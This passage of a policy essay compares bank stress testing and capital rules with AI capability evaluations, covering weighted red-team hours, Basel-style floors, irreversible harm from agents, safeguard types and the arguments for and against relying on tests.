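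The discipline defence depends on developers reducing risk in response to the test. A fixed capability threshold can instead reward them for weak elicitation, because a low score lets them avoid paying for safeguards.

One of Mehta's other measures tries to reverse this incentive by counting how thoroughly people have tested a model:

**Cumulative red-team hours = sum of (hours × independence × access)**

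Each evaluator's hours count for more if the evaluator is independent and has deeper access. Mehta suggests an access weight of 1 for people who can examine the model's internal workings and 0.2 for those who can only send it ordinary requests. If a company's own team has an independence weight of 0.3 and works 1,000 hours with full access, its work counts as 300 hours. If an outside team has an independence weight of 1 and works 500 hours with ordinary access, its work counts as 100 hours. Giving the outside team full access would raise its contribution to 500 hours and double the total from 400 to 800.

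A low total would require a developer to apply more safeguards, so neglecting to test would cost money. Hours are a crude measure, since a weak team can work for many hours and find little. Mehta suggests discounting hours that repeat earlier work, and describes the access weights as placeholders. No one has tried the proposal, but the principle does not depend on these numbers. Anthropic applied it in 2025, when uncertainty about Claude Opus 4 was enough for the company to add safeguards.

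Another idea comes from Basel's limit on gaming by banks that calculate their own risk weights. Under the latest rules, a bank's figure for risk-weighted assets must be at least 72.5% of the figure from a standard method. If the standard method gives $100 billion and the bank's model gives $60 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. Mehta proposes standard scoring rules for AI that would similarly limit how far a developer could lower its own estimate. This would work for factors such as how many systems a model can reach, but less well for hidden abilities, which the standard method may also miss.

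Partial adoption of safeguards also helps less in AI than in banking. If nine out of ten banks hold more capital, the system is much safer, because the nine can survive the failure of the tenth. An attacker looking for help with a weapon needs only one capable model with weak protection. Safeguards at nine out of ten developers may slow the attacker down, but they provide less than nine-tenths of the protection that safeguards at all ten would. In the United States, some risky lending moved from tested banks to small banks that could fail without much wider damage. Misuse that moved to an untested AI developer could be just as harmful as before.

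### What AI has in place of capital

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) argues, for three reasons, that AI agents, which are models that take actions rather than only answering questions, have no equivalent of a bank's capital. Nagaraj and Lee are Federal Reserve economists, but the paper is preliminary and does not represent the central bank's views.

Bank capital and the losses it covers are both sums of money, but an AI agent might leak a customer's records and also make a wrong payment, and there is no agreed way to weigh one harm against the other. Capital can cover a loss from any source, whereas spare human reviewers cannot make up for a missing way to undo a payment. Capital also works after the loss, so it doesn't help when the loss is permanent, as when a thief still has a copied database after the company pays compensation.

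They adapt the standard formula for expected loan losses to show why the last point matters most:

**Expected harm = chance of a harmful action × severity × reach**

**Severity = size of the harm × (1 − share detected × share repaired)**

Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of doing something harmful at each step. Over 200 steps, the chance of at least one harmful action is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. If the company detects 90% of such actions and can repair 90% of the damage it detects, 19% of the harm remains. If the damage is permanent, all the harm remains, however good the detection. The company can then reduce expected harm only by making the action less likely or limiting what the agent can reach.

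Nagaraj and Lee prove that no amount of detection can replace prevention when harm is irreversible, assuming nobody can intercept the irreversible action in time. That assumption is realistic for an agent that deletes a database in a second, but less so for someone trying to make a biological weapon, who would probably need months of laboratory work and many conversations with a model. A developer that monitors its users might notice such a person in time to stop them. Their analysis concerns agents already in use, so applying it to capability tests is an inference, but it suggests that late detection is more useful against biological misuse than against fast attacks on computers.

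Some AI safeguards share part of bank capital's ability to cover unforeseen losses, as the next table shows. Its entries are also inferences rather than measured results.

| Safeguard | Protection against dangers nobody tested for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filters for particular topics | Little | Cover only misuse that their designers expected |
| Security against theft of the model | Broad, but only against thieves | Does nothing about authorised users |
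| Release only to approved customers | Fairly broad | Excludes honest users and may admit a dishonest one |
| Limits on the systems a model can reach | Broad | Makes the model less useful, and staff may relax them later |
| Monitoring and the power to withdraw a model | Broad, if someone notices in time | Cannot undo permanent harm |

Limits on who can use a model and what it can access are the closest equivalent to bank capital, because they reduce the damage whatever the cause. They also burden developers immediately, much as capital requirements burden bank shareholders. But a developer cannot add these limits into a single figure, as a bank does when it shows that it has 12% capital where the rule requires 10%. The developer has to check whether the limits together cover each serious way the model could cause harm. Someone must think of those ways first, which brings back some of the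 reliance on foresight that capital removes.

The 2016 European finding, that banks could game a stress test and still become safer, applies only partly to AI, because a safeguard built for one danger may do nothing about another that the developer has underestimated.

### If scrutiny matters more than publicity

In the 2016 European test, risk fell most at the banks that the ECB questioned most, while publicity and higher capital targets made no measurable difference. If AI developers respond the same way, publishing a system card will improve safety less than having an informed outsider dispute the figures before release. This may be the easiest part of the bank precedent to apply to AI, because an outsider can ask a developer to justify its estimate without a common unit of safety or an agreed pass mark.

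The EU already uses a similar approach. Its AI Office has held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers since 2025, and the European Commission says it prefers to try these before using its formal powers. But the ECB had its own estimates to compare with the banks' figures. Without independent estimates of what models can do, the AI Office would mostly be asking developers to explain their own numbers.

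Scrutiny of this kind also suits laws that regulate companies rather than products. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should cover large AI developers, not particular models or uses. An examiner responsible for a whole company could ask how it chooses its tests and what it does with unreleased models, while a reviewer of one finished model would probably ask these questions too late.

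The American evidence gives less support to private questioning. Citigroup fixed its planning only after a public rejection, and Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors acted too slowly on what they knew. Questions probably work best when a company expects them to lead to consequences it wants to avoid.

Supervisors may also grow too friendly with the companies they question. Wills thinks this risk is greatest where industry pays much more than government, as AI companies do. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether confidential questioning has become too lenient. Kok and colleagues later found that scrutiny works only at banks that already manage risk well. If the same is true of AI developers, the least careful ones may benefit least from it.

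### The case for relying on the tests

Developers have to decide what safeguards a model needs whether or not they test it. Without tests, they would have to rely on expert opinion or wait for something to go wrong. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, experts greatly overestimated how well novices with AI would do. Waiting for incidents is reasonable for minor faults but not for biological weapons. Even a mediocre test can therefore be better than these alternatives.

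Running tests also gives people practice. Van Loo's *Stress Testing Governance* compares bank stress tests with exercises in which organisations rehearse a disaster. Some evidence suggests that intense simulations help firefighting units and air traffic controllers perform better in real emergencies, though it is stronger for individuals than for whole organisations. Practice was also one of Anthropic's reasons for protecting Claude Opus 4 early.

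The benefit depends on who runs the test. Bill Dudley, then president of the New York Fed, said in 2011 that a supervisor who gave banks detailed instructions for every test would be like a parent who shows a child how to solve each homework problem and never finds out whether the child could do it alone. *DFAST monoculture is its own test* cites the remark as a reason to make banks run their own tests alongside the Federal Reserve's. For AI, the same argument is a reason not to replace developers' own searches with one official set of questions, even if that set is harder to game.

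Repeated tests also leave records. A 2025 result becomes more useful in 2026 because evaluators can compare it with what users managed to do and with what better elicitation later revealed. These comparisons could eventually supply some of the loss history that AI lacks, but only if developers keep their old methods and results and let others examine them.

Van Loo suggests that governments should consider requiring stress tests where a failure could greatly harm society and the business would not bear the full cost. AI developers fit both conditions. This supports requiring them to test their models, which is a weaker claim than saying a model can be trusted because it passed.

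### The case against relying on them

A test can make people less careful. Aikman thinks this has started to happen in banking, where supervisors' tests have drifted towards "implicit certification". The main example is the Bank of England's 2021 test, which assumed that world growth fell to about seven standard deviations below its historical average. In that scenario, the British banks' combined capital ratio fell by only five to six percentage points, and no major bank fell below its minimum.

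Aikman finds this hard to believe. The assumed slump was about as severe as the one in 2020, when financial markets recovered only after massive intervention by central banks, and the test left out much of the panic that would follow without such help. A measure of bank weakness based on share prices suggested that the British banks would be £50–60 billion short of capital in a severe market fall. That measure uses a different scenario and minimum level of capital, so its result does not prove the test wrong. British banks had also become much stronger since 2008. But the test could hardly show whether the banking system was very strong or the model was too mild.

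The IMF, an outside tester, reported less reassuring results than the Bank of England. In October 2020 it found that around 30% of the world's most important banks would fall below a capital ratio of 8% in its scenario. The two tests covered different banks and used different assumptions, so this is only weak evidence that a tester's independence affects the results. Aikman also suspects that repeated good results encourage banks and investors to take more risk, but does not measure this effect.

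AI developers have more reason than a central bank to prefer a comforting result, because they profit from releasing the model. Customers and governments may also treat a finding of "no evidence of a dangerous ability" as evidence that the model lacks that ability.

Even a correct warning may achieve nothing. Van Loo describes how hundreds of American officials rehearsed a pandemic in 2019 and found critical weaknesses, which the government had not fixed when COVID-19 arrived. Van Loo argues more broadly that such exercises are too often secret, too focused on past disasters, or without consequences. AI capability tests also lack consequences wherever developers are free to choose how to respond to the results.

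All these errors do more damage when the harm is permanent. Suppose delaying a model causes its developer and users one unit of harm, and releasing a dangerous model causes some larger expected harm. In the earlier example, a 2.4% chance of danger remained after a good test, so release makes sense only if that larger harm is less than about 42 units (1 ÷ 0.024). After a poor test, the remaining chance was 13%, which lowers the limit to about 8 units. The harm from a possible epidemic, compared with that from a modest commercial delay, would exceed either limit many times over, unless few people who could get the model would be both willing and able to misuse it.

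How much evidence a developer needs therefore depends on whether it can reverse its decision to release a model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add safeguards or withdraw the model if a test turns out to be wrong, though it cannot undo harm that has already happened. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them. A clean test result then has to remain correct for as long as anyone keeps a copy, even if people use tools and prompting methods that did not exist at the time of the test.
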